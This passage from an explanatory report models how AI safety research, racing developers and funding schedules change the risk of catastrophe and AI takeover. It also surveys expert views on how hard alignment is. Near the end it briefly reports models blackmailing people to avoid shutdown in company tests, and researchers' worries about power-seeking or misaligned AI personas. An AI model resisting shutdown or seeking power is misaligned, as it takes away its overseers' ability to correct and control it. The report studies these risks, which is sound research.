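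Gan acknowledges that treating the safety-case regime as a pause is a further assumption. The AI Futures Project expects such a regime to reduce risk partly by giving companies reason to choose safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw any that misbehave. If these measures accounted for half of the reduction in hazard (on a logarithmic scale), a month of research would remove only about 4.3 percent. On the other hand, a safety-case regime would add more of its time late in the takeoff period, when less hazard remains, so research would have to be more productive to achieve the same 40 percent reduction.

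Using a single figure for productivity also overstates how much a pause reduces risk. If research is equally likely to be useless or twice as productive as Gan's fit implies, a year's pause leaves a risk of either 76 or 17 percent. The average is 46 percent, compared with 40 percent when using the single figure.

The guarantees are even more sensitive to whether knowledge carries over to stronger AI. If half of that knowledge stops working over the takeoff period, Gan's policy of learning first requires productivity above the fitted value. It would be worse if research could not reduce the hazard below some floor. The final AI's hazard has to fall by a factor of 57 to get below the ceiling, so if research could not remove the last 2 percent of it, no amount of time would be enough.

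Estimates of the learning rate also differ widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supposes that the risk falls from 50 to 49 percent in a year, which removes about 3 percent of the cumulative hazard, compared with 64 percent in Gan's fit. The settings differ, since researchers in Gan's model have far more capable AI to study and to help them. But if the slower rate applied during the takeoff period, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk only from 75 to 74.7 percent.

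We can be much more confident that extra time for safety research lowers the risk than about how much it does. At the start of Gan's takeoff period, a one-month pause lowers the risk as long as research removes more than 0.17 percent of later hazard a month, which is a fiftieth of the fitted rate. That margin depends on Gan's assumption about how safe it is to keep using the first AI in the takeoff period. If that AI's state hazard were ten times as high, research would have to remove at least 1.7 percent a month.

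## Does safety research still lower risk when developers compete?

The risk curves so far assume that a single planner, developer or regulator decides how much safety effort to apply. But several companies are racing to build advanced AI, and how careful each one is depends partly on its rivals. A new safety method can therefore change how fast developers go as well as how dangerous their systems are. If they respond by taking bigger risks, the method will reduce the chance of catastrophe less than the risk curve predicts.

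### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out an early model of such a race:

1. Each of n teams has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
4. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

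A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ is how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is a large advantage when µ is 1 but a small one when µ is 10.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

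s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Teams take full precautions if µ is at least e × n. With e at 1 and µ at 2, two teams are completely safe, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 percent risk of disaster. The table shows how the risk changes when teams know more.

| Whose skill each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
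| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have a chance of winning. When every team's skill is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has to be less careful on safety when the second team is close behind.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that extra competitors make everyone less reckless. In that model, an unsafe activity threatens all players if it passes an unknown threshold, and most of the danger comes from adding the second competitor.

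### When more resources make a race safer

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety slows the firm down but lowers the conditional risk, the probability of doom given that AGI arrives. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the conditional risk rises.

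This produces a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, they expect to lose by achieving it but race anyway. Suppose a firm values a safe win at 100 and doom at −100. If the conditional risk is 40 percent, reaching AGI first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. If more competitors push the risk up to 60 percent, reaching AGI first is worth −20. But losing to an equally risky rival is worth −60, because the firm faces the same risk of doom with no chance of a safe win. Dziuda gives this reason for racing in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work.

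Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the conditional risk if the market is below the critical size and raises it if the market is above that size. Impatience may explain this. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon, so it favors speed. Extra resources shorten the wait, so the firm has less to gain from speed and can put a larger share into safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI wants to delay it, so it holds back on speed. With extra resources, going slowly delays AGI by less, so the firm has less reason to hold back.

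Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a different condition by asking what happens when computing power gets cheaper. In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

and performance is proportional to (capability compute)^β. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, a developer with a 20 percent risk would see it rise to 23 percent, even though it had doubled its safety work. With θ at 0.5, the risk would fall to 17 percent.

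Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many parameter values and found that, among identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely whenever θ is above α ÷ β. This condition is equivalent to η being above 1 in the terms used for rising requirements, if capability is measured by spending.

### How developers can cancel the gain

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent × capability ÷ safety technology. With safety technology at 1, developers stop at a capability of 5, where the risk is 10 percent. A breakthrough then doubles safety technology. If developers stay at 5, the risk falls to 5 percent. If they use the breakthrough to go to 7.5, the risk falls only to 7.5 percent, which is half the reduction. If they go to 10, the risk is 10 percent again.

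Developers may respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls this risk compensation and compares it to people taking more risks when they wear seatbelts. Seatbelts usually still save lives. Competition makes risk compensation stronger, because a developer that doesn't take more risks when safety improves may lose to one that does.

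Adding safety research to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows that the kind of research matters. With e at 1 and µ at 4, five teams that know neither their own skill nor their rivals' choose a safety level of 0.8 and run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If researchers then halve the speed a team loses for any given level of safety, for example by inventing tests that take one week instead of two, the effect is the same as doubling µ. The teams then take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero.

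Suppose researchers find a training method that reduces the danger by the same percentage at every safety level. Cutting corners still gains a team as much speed as before but does less harm, so teams cut more corners.

| Danger removed at every safety level | Safety level teams choose | Risk if they hadn't responded | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.69 | 18% | 28% |
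| 40% | 0.13 | 12% | 52% |
| 80% | 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 2% | 10% |

When research modestly improves a safety method, the competing teams cut their own precautions by so much that the overall risk rises. Once they have dropped all precautions, they can no longer offset further improvements, so more research lowers the risk. But the method has to remove more than 80 percent of the danger before the risk falls below its starting level.

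Modeling Cooperation considers an outright increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires an improvement that works equally well at all levels of performance, as in this example, and a particular rule for who wins. A partial offset requires much weaker assumptions.

Safety research most reliably lowers risk when developers can't increase capability much further even if they want to. In the first example, if going beyond a capability of 6 were prohibitively expensive, the risk after the breakthrough would be at most 6 percent. Reckless developers are more likely to be at such a limit already, so a small improvement in safety may lower risk more among them than among fairly careful developers, who can still become less cautious.

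### How large the offset might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan quantifies the offset for three labs in the takeoff period. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. The table shows the results when safety research is more or less productive than in Gan's baseline.

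| Safety productivity | Compute spent on capability research | Risk if labs kept their original speed | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times baseline | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times baseline | 95% | 32% | 44% |

For improvements above the baseline, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. An estimate that ignored the labs' response would overstate the research's benefit by roughly 35 to 50 percent. A binding rule that kept capability research at 50 percent of compute would preserve the whole gain.

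Labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. More productive research makes each month of delay remove more of the danger ahead, but it also leaves less danger to remove. When productivity is below the baseline, the first effect is stronger, so raising it from 0.75 to 1 leads labs to slow down, and the risk falls by 14 percentage points instead of the 11 it would fall if their speed stayed the same. These figures come from the same illustrative risk judgements as Gan's single-lab model. The calculation also fixes every lab's safety share at 5 percent, so it measures only the offset from greater speed.

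Safety research would keep its full benefit if the level of danger didn't affect how fast developers go. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because the loss from a shared catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. On this view, developers don't slow down when the risk is high or speed up when safety research lowers it.

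### When restraint can hold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that danger can restrain firms if they can watch and respond to each other. In the model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold rises at 90 percent of the firms' top speed. If both firms keep to that pace, there is no risk. If both go at top speed, they move further above the threshold every month, and disaster eventually becomes certain.

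When the danger above the threshold is low, both firms race. When it is high, pacing (staying close to the threshold) is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, so the same amount of safety research is compatible with both no risk and certain disaster. Faster safety research makes pacing possible in more cases and racing in fewer. But it can't rule out racing altogether, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

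Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, since a firm could build up a larger lead before its rival reacted. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms decide when to stop for good. If each firm would learn too slowly that its rival had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, information makes the race more dangerous because teams choose their safety levels only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, and the team has no later chance to reward the rival's restraint.

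### Whether developers use the research

For safety research to lower risk, developers also have to apply it to the systems they build. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but has a competitor a year behind. This developer adopts the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness they sacrifice, so techniques that sacrifice less usefulness make its systems safer. It may also devote more resources to safety as its lead grows, because further progress is worth less to it, although its advances tend to spread to rivals.

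A company that adopts safety measures mainly to satisfy regulators, critics or its own staff may ignore a technique that would remove more risk at a lower cost. Redwood Research therefore recommends giving weight to techniques that outsiders can check and that still work when the company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed.

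## How does the choice of curve change what extra effort is worth?

Two funders can agree on today's risk and on what the risk would be with ten times as much safety effort, yet disagree by a factor of 2,400 about the value of the next grant. This can happen if they assume differently shaped curves between those two points.

### Four curves through the same two points

Let x be total safety effort as a multiple of the effort so far, so that x is 1 today. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 20 percent at x = 1 and would be 10 percent at x = 10. Four quite different curves fit both figures:

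| Curve | Risk | Risk at x = 5 | Risk at x = 100 | Fall per unit at x = 1 | Fall per unit at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.2x^(−0.301) | 12.3% | 5% | 6.0 points | 0.30 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.2 − 0.1·log₁₀x | 13.0% | 0% | 4.3 points | 0.43 points |
| Exponential | 0.2e^(−0.077(x−1)) | 14.7% | 0.01% | 1.5 points | 0.77 points |
| Logistic | 0.2/(1+e^(x−10)) | 19.9% | Practically 0% | 0.0025 points | 5.0 points |

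On the power law, each doubling of effort removes 19 percent of the remaining risk (Hazem guessed 5 percent). On the logarithmic curve, each doubling lowers the risk by three percentage points. On the exponential curve, each additional unit of effort removes 7.4 percent of the remaining risk. The logistic curve has its threshold at x = 10.

The last two columns give the slope of each curve. One unit of effort equals all the work the field has done so far, so most funders can add only a small fraction of a unit. If the field has put in 1,000 researcher-years, another 10 would lower the risk by 0.06 points on the power law and by 0.000025 points on the logistic curve. At x = 10 the ranking is exactly reversed, and the logistic curve is 17 times as steep as the power law.

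Between x = 1 and x = 10, all four curves remove an average of 1.1 points per unit and differ only in how that reduction is spread across the range. Beyond x = 10, the total reduction also differs. On the logistic curve, five more units would remove nearly all of the remaining 10 points, while on the power law, 90 more units would remove only half of them. The logarithmic curve reaches zero at x = 100 and gives negative probabilities after that.

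### Does neglect make work more valuable?

Funders who compare causes often favor neglected ones because they expect the first people to work on a problem to find the easiest gains. Suppose two dangers follow the same curve, one with a total effort of 1 and the other with a total of 10. An extra unit of effort on the neglected danger removes 20 times as much risk as an extra unit on the other if the curve is a power law, 10 times as much if it is logarithmic and only twice as much if it is exponential. On the logistic curve, it removes about 1/2,000 as much.

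*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that even with diminishing returns, a more neglected cause may not have the higher marginal impact, for example because the two causes may lie on different curves. A danger on the exponential curve with 1 unit of total effort behind it falls by 1.5 points per extra unit, while one on the logarithmic curve with 2 units behind it falls by 2.2.

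Returns may also increase at first. In the discussion of *A cause can be too neglected*, Pablo Stafforini quotes Caspar Oesterheld, who expects many interventions to have increasing returns early on because of learning, economies of scale and specialization. In AI safety, this seems most likely for a new research area, where people have to build tools and train newcomers before they get many results.

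### Spreading, concentrating and coordinating

Suppose a funder has nine units to spend and faces two separate dangers, each at x = 1 on the same type of curve. The table shows the total points of risk the money removes across both dangers. The last column shows the prediction from multiplying today's slope by nine.

| Curve | All nine units on one danger | Split evenly between two | Nine times today's slope |
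|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 | 16.1 | 54 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 14.8 | 39 |
| Exponential | 10 | 11.7 | 14 |
| Logistic | 10 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Splitting the money between the two dangers is better on the first three curves, though it makes little difference on the exponential curve. On the logistic curve, splitting wastes nearly all of the money because neither danger gets enough to come close to the threshold.

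The usual rule of giving each dollar to whatever cause currently benefits most also fails when there is a threshold. Suppose a funder has 12 units to divide between two dangers, one on the exponential curve and one on the logistic curve. The next small sum always reduces the exponential danger more, so a funder following the rule spends all 12 units there and removes 12.1 points. Spending all 12 on the logistic danger would remove 19.0 points.

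Increasing returns can justify gambling. On the logistic curve, 4.5 units spent on one danger remove 0.2 points. If the funder first bets those units on a fair coin flip that leaves either nine units or none, the expected reduction is 5 points. On the power law, the same bet would lower the expected reduction from 8 points to 5.

The last column shows why estimates of the value of one more researcher can't be scaled up to a large program. A tenfold increase in effort adds nine times today's effort, so scaling up means multiplying today's slope by nine. On the power law, this gives a reduction of 54 points, when there are only 20 to remove. On the logistic curve, the reduction is 450 times as large as this estimate.

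If nine funders have one unit each, the first to give on the logistic curve removes 0.004 points and the last removes 4.6, so nobody has much reason to go first. They could solve this by each promising to give only if the other eight do. On the power law they don't need such an agreement, because the first unit removes 3.8 points whatever the others do, and the ninth removes 0.3.

### Do small contributors matter?

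The value of a small donation depends on the total effort by the time the danger arrives, including everyone else's later work. On the logistic curve, giving would be pointless only if the total stayed near x = 1. If others are going to bring it to 10, a contribution of 0.01 units removes 0.05 points on the logistic curve and only 0.003 on the power law. A donor who expects the field to grow therefore has a reason to give to it if there is a threshold ahead, but a reason to give elsewhere if returns diminish quickly.

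Nobody knows how much others will do, and allowing for this uncertainty brings the curves' estimates of the value of extra effort closer together. Suppose total effort is equally likely to end up anywhere from 1 to 19 units. The expected value of one more unit is then 0.65 points on the power law, 0.71 on the logarithmic curve, 0.83 on the exponential and 1.1 on the logistic. The 2,400-fold gap shrinks to less than twofold because, if there is a threshold, a donor has a reasonable chance of giving where the curve is steep.

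This works only if the threshold lies within the plausible range. If total effort is sure to be between 1 and 5, an extra unit of effort is worth 1.9 points on the power law and 0.03 on the logistic curve.

### Averaging over curves

A funder who can't decide between the four curves can average their risks at each level of effort, weighting each curve by how likely it is to be right. The marginal value of effort is then the average of the four slopes, with the same weights.

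If the four curves are weighted equally, the next unit of effort at x = 1 removes 3.0 points. The power law accounts for 51 percent of that, the logarithmic curve for 36 percent, the exponential for 13 percent and the logistic for almost nothing. At x = 10, the next unit removes 1.6 points, and the logistic curve accounts for 77 percent of that. The marginal value comes mostly from whichever curve is steepest at the current level of effort.

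Being 90 percent confident in a threshold therefore lowers the value of early work far less than being certain of it. Someone who gives the logistic curve a 90 percent chance and the power law 10 percent should value the next unit of effort at 0.6 points, which is a tenth of the power-law figure. Certainty in the logistic curve would reduce the value to a 2,400th of that figure.

With equal weights, the averaged curve's slope falls from 3.0 points per unit at x = 1 to 0.7 at x = 5, then climbs back to 1.6 at x = 10. A funder who stops when a unit removes less than one point would stop at about x = 3.2. But the next 8.8 units would remove 9.1 points, slightly more than one each on average. Diminishing returns so far are therefore weak evidence against a much larger program.

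After a lot of work, most of the remaining risk comes from the most pessimistic curve. At x = 100 the average risk is 1.25 percent, nearly all of it from the power law. Martin Weitzman found a similar result for discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones. He showed that someone who discounts exponentially but is unsure of the rate should discount the far-distant future at the lowest rate they think possible.

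The same mathematics applies when risk falls exponentially at an unknown rate, as in Jones's model, where the effectiveness of spending is unknown. If the rate in the exponential curve is equally likely to be 0.077 or 0.0077, the average risk at x = 100 is 4.7 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the slower rate.

The pessimistic case doesn't always determine the average risk at high effort. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) proves that someone who discounts hyperbolically, at a rate that falls with time, should discount the far future using the harmonic mean of the possible rates. On the matching risk curve, the odds of success are proportional to effort E, so a fraction k ÷ (E + k) of the risk remains. If k is equally likely to be 1 or 10, the average risk at high effort is about what it would be if k were 5.5, and the easier case,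 k = 1, still contributes about a tenth of that risk.

### Research now or growth now?

The shape of the curve also affects when people should do safety work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People can't see distant problems clearly, so early research may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

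Other kinds of work are worth more if they happen early, such as finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction, acquiring skills, and recruiting people. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord concluded that people should put more effort into growth and setting direction over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks after that.

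If the date of the danger is known, this conclusion doesn't depend on which of the four curves is right. An hour of recruiting that leads to ten hours of equally useful research before the deadline adds ten times as much to total effort as an hour of research, and more total effort means less risk on every curve. The curve's shape matters when the date is uncertain, because an early danger leaves less time for effort to build up.

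### Preparing for early or late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work aimed at two scenarios. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in the other it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Using median estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the first model gives

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

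The early scenario is 0.22 times as likely as the late one, but work on it is 1.5 times as relevant because people can foresee it more clearly. The late scenario will have received ten times as much work by the time it matters, so on a logarithmic curve each unit of work on it is worth a tenth as much as a unit on the early one. Early AI therefore deserves more attention than its probability suggests. The estimates behind the factor of ten ranged from 1.4 to 30.

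In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work also attracts more work, so raising the total by 1 percent today keeps it 1 percent higher from then on. On a logarithmic curve, a 1 percent increase is worth the same whatever the total, so the factor of ten no longer applies. The value of an extra unit depends instead on how much work each problem has already received, because one unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The late problem had received three times as much work, so the ratio of the value of early work to late work is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on late AI is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

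Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models, and warns that the results depend quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption. The table shows both calculations repeated with the other curves, assuming total effort reaches 1 if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. Numbers above 1 favor preparing for early AI.

| Curve | Work has only a direct effect | Work also attracts more work |
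|---|---|---|
| Power law | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Logarithmic | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Exponential | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Logistic | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |

Returns diminish on both the power law and the exponential curve, but in both models the power law favors preparing for early AI and the exponential curve favors preparing for late AI. With these estimates, the direct effect favors early AI only if an extra unit of effort is less than a third as valuable when total effort is ten times as large. On the logistic curve, the result depends on which scenario brings total effort near the threshold. If the totals were 10 and 100 instead of 1 and 10, nearly all the value would lie in preparing for early AI.

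Ord later accepted that Cotton-Barratt's argument is a reason to do more research early. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its value, whatever the risk curve. Ord also says that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. The size of this extra factor depends on the curve, and in the example with totals of 1 and 10, it could be 20, 10, 2 or 1/2,000.

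Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares two effects of AI arriving soon. Fewer other people will have worked on the problem, but a group that wants to help will also have had less time to build up its own money and staff. On a logarithmic curve, these effects cancel exactly if the group always supplies the same share of total effort. A group with a 1 percent share removes about 0.04 points of risk whether total effort is 1 or 10. As total effort grows from 1 to 10, the group's contribution falls from 0.06 points to 0.03 on the power law and rises from 0.015 to 0.077 on the exponential curve.

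Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most influence if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away. People who can start direct work at once have the most influence at the shorter end of that range, and funders at the longer end, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well.

### How fast to spend

A funder with an endowment has to choose between spending now and letting the money grow. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, look for the schedule that gives the best chance of a good outcome when nobody knows the date of AGI. Their funder buys research, and influence over the companies that build AI. Both have diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 23 percent more research a year. Both also lose value over time if the funder stops paying for them.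 Together they determine preparedness, S, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. In the easy case, success has a 25 percent chance if AGI arrives at once, and an even chance takes 5.5 more units of preparedness. In the medium case these figures are 10 percent and 22 units, and in the hard case 4 percent and 64 units. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

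| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. They tentatively recommended at least 5 percent, and up to 35 percent in some cases.

If the problem is harder, it is best to spend faster when AGI is close and more slowly when it is far off. The best schedule also depends on how much money the funder starts with, mainly because the success curve is S-shaped. A rich funder can spend enough to reach the steep part right away, while a poorer one saves to reach it later.

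Yet a logistic curve for preparedness doesn't produce a threshold in spending. In Cook and Corlouer's figures, raising the endowment from $0.4 billion to $4 billion increases the chance of success from 9 to 32 percent, after a discount for later dates, and raising it to $40 billion increases the chance to 67 percent. The first increase adds about 6 percentage points per billion dollars and the second about 1. Diminishing returns to spending and the uncertain date of AGI flatten the S-shaped curve, so the first dollars can do the most good even if preparedness has a threshold.

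Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random and found that the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. But every run used a logistic success function, so this doesn't test a change of curve. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* comes closer. It assumes that success requires an unknown amount of research, which follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). With a median AGI date of about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent for the first decade. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

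In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is likely to come sooner, even though their curves differ. The claim that funders should spend much more than 3 percent a year is less secure. The log-normal model gives lower rates, but only partly because of its curve. It also assumes that money left over after AGI arrives has value. In an earlier version without that assumption, funders spent a much larger share of their money each decade.

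Mistakes about the date are harmful but not disastrous in the logistic model. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares median dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong date would raise the chance of success by 20 to 40 percent, in relative terms, by switching to the right schedule. Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the earlier date would make very little difference.

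A threshold can make it better to save money than to spend it quickly, even when AGI is near. In one of Cook and Corlouer's cases, the median date for AGI is 2030, but the chance of success would be only 0.1 percent if AGI arrived immediately. No affordable amount of spending would reach the steep part of the curve in time, so the best plan is to save the money in case AGI arrives later than expected.

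## What do experts think more safety effort would achieve?

Alignment researchers have opinions about the numbers these models have to assume, such as how productive safety research is. They usually say how hard they think the problem is, or how much risk would remain if people tried harder, but they rarely draw a curve of risk against effort.

### A scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that places alignment on a scale of difficulty from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo program and P vs NP in between. Engineers developed the steam engine by trial and error, while Apollo took a huge organized effort. P vs NP, a question about computation that experts have failed to settle for decades, stands for problems that need an idea money alone can't buy.

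The graph reflects an approach in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out plans for three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, current techniques are enough for alignment. In the intermediate one, alignment takes substantial further work, and in the pessimistic one, it is impossible. An Anthropic researcher said at the time that staff views averaged out to roughly equal chances for each scenario, because there was hardly any evidence yet.

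The probabilities someone gives to the five levels of difficulty imply how they should expect risk to fall as effort grows. Suppose they give each level a 20 percent chance, and failing to solve alignment means catastrophe. The risk is then 80 percent with almost no effort, 60 percent with enough effort for a steam engine, 40 percent with enough for Apollo, and 20 percent with enough for P vs NP, and it never falls further. If each level takes many times as much work as the one before, risk falls roughly with the logarithm of effort until it reaches 20 percent. Someone certain that alignment is as hard as Apollo would instead expect little reduction in risk until effort reached that scale, and so would expect little from today's budgets.

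### Where researchers place the problem now

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says current models are pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away misbehavior they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the trivial or steam engine level of difficulty. But he thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and that researchers have seen little evidence against it. He is somewhat skeptical that alignment is at the P vs NP level, though one commenter on his post thinks it is probably much harder than that.

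Hubinger's main reason is that the hard parts haven't arrived yet. In early 2024 he gave probabilities that each of three problems would prove catastrophic:

- 5 to 10 percent that training models to predict text would produce misaligned ones, which he has since cut to 1 to 5 percent
- 10 to 15 percent that later training would accidentally favor a misaligned persona
- 20 to 25 percent that training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, would produce agents that seek power

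By late 2025 developers had done little training of the third kind, so success so far is poor evidence about the problem that worried him most.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic, but *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives two examples with very different returns to effort. The team added some training data and prompts to stop misbehavior such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward it fell to essentially zero in the company's tests. The team also spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks without clear right answers, but it made little progress and doesn't really know why.

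Leike thinks people may not have to align superintelligence themselves if they can build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies that the tools made the remaining staff about 11 to 33 percent more productive.

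In January 2026 Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, a researcher whose new nonprofit, Resolution, pursues neglected safety ideas predicted a "phase shift" once models surpass their human supervisors, after which existing experiments would stop being informative.

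The disagreement is clearest between Hubinger and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, he wrote that things would be terrible if everyone quit, but that current investment seems to be working and people outside Anthropic should do something else. On this view, risk would rise sharply if safety effort fell below today's level, but would barely fall if effort increased. Hubinger agreed that current investment is working, but expects the problem to become substantially harder. So they largely agree about how effort affects risk today, but disagree about whether that will change. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) supports Hubinger by arguing that alignment has improved with capability, but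 not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has come closer than most to stating how risk varies with safety effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in the amount of political will and the time it provides for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
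|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and slow AI development | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company works with limited compute | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 75 percent under Plan E and 7 percent under Plan A. He told Transformer that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". If Plan E allows one month of safety work, Plan A allows 120 times as much, and the average elasticity of risk between the two is roughly 0.5. Hazem's guess of a 5 percent cut in risk per doubling implies an elasticity of only 0.07.

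The two ends of the range don't determine how risk falls in between, but Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on making Plans C and D go better is some evidence of diminishing returns. If risk fell in a straight line over the ten years, a nine-month lead would remove only 5 of the 68 percentage points. If safety work had little effect before a threshold of several years, the lead would remove almost nothing. The advice makes more sense if the first months of work, or the first small team, remove far more risk than later ones. But C and D would also deserve attention if A and B were unlikely to happen.

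The AI Futures Project's judgements also fit diminishing returns. If safety work removed the same share of the hazard every month, Greenblatt's two figures would imply 2.4 percent a month, and a one-year lead would leave a 64 percent risk. The AI Futures Project starts from the same 75 percent risk but expects about 40 percent under a regime that Gan models as a one-year pause. The two sets of judgements are easier to reconcile if the first year removes a much larger share of the hazard than the average year.

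These figures still don't show how much research alone would lower the risk. Plan A has more safety work than Plan E, but it also has slower development and governments willing to enforce caution. The cumulative hazard is 19 times lower under Plan A than under Plan E. If research and the other changes each cut it by the same factor, research alone would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 27 percent, compared with 7 percent under Plan A. Countries may also be more likely to cooperate after a frightening accident, in which case Plan A would tend to happen in worlds where alignment is unusually hard.

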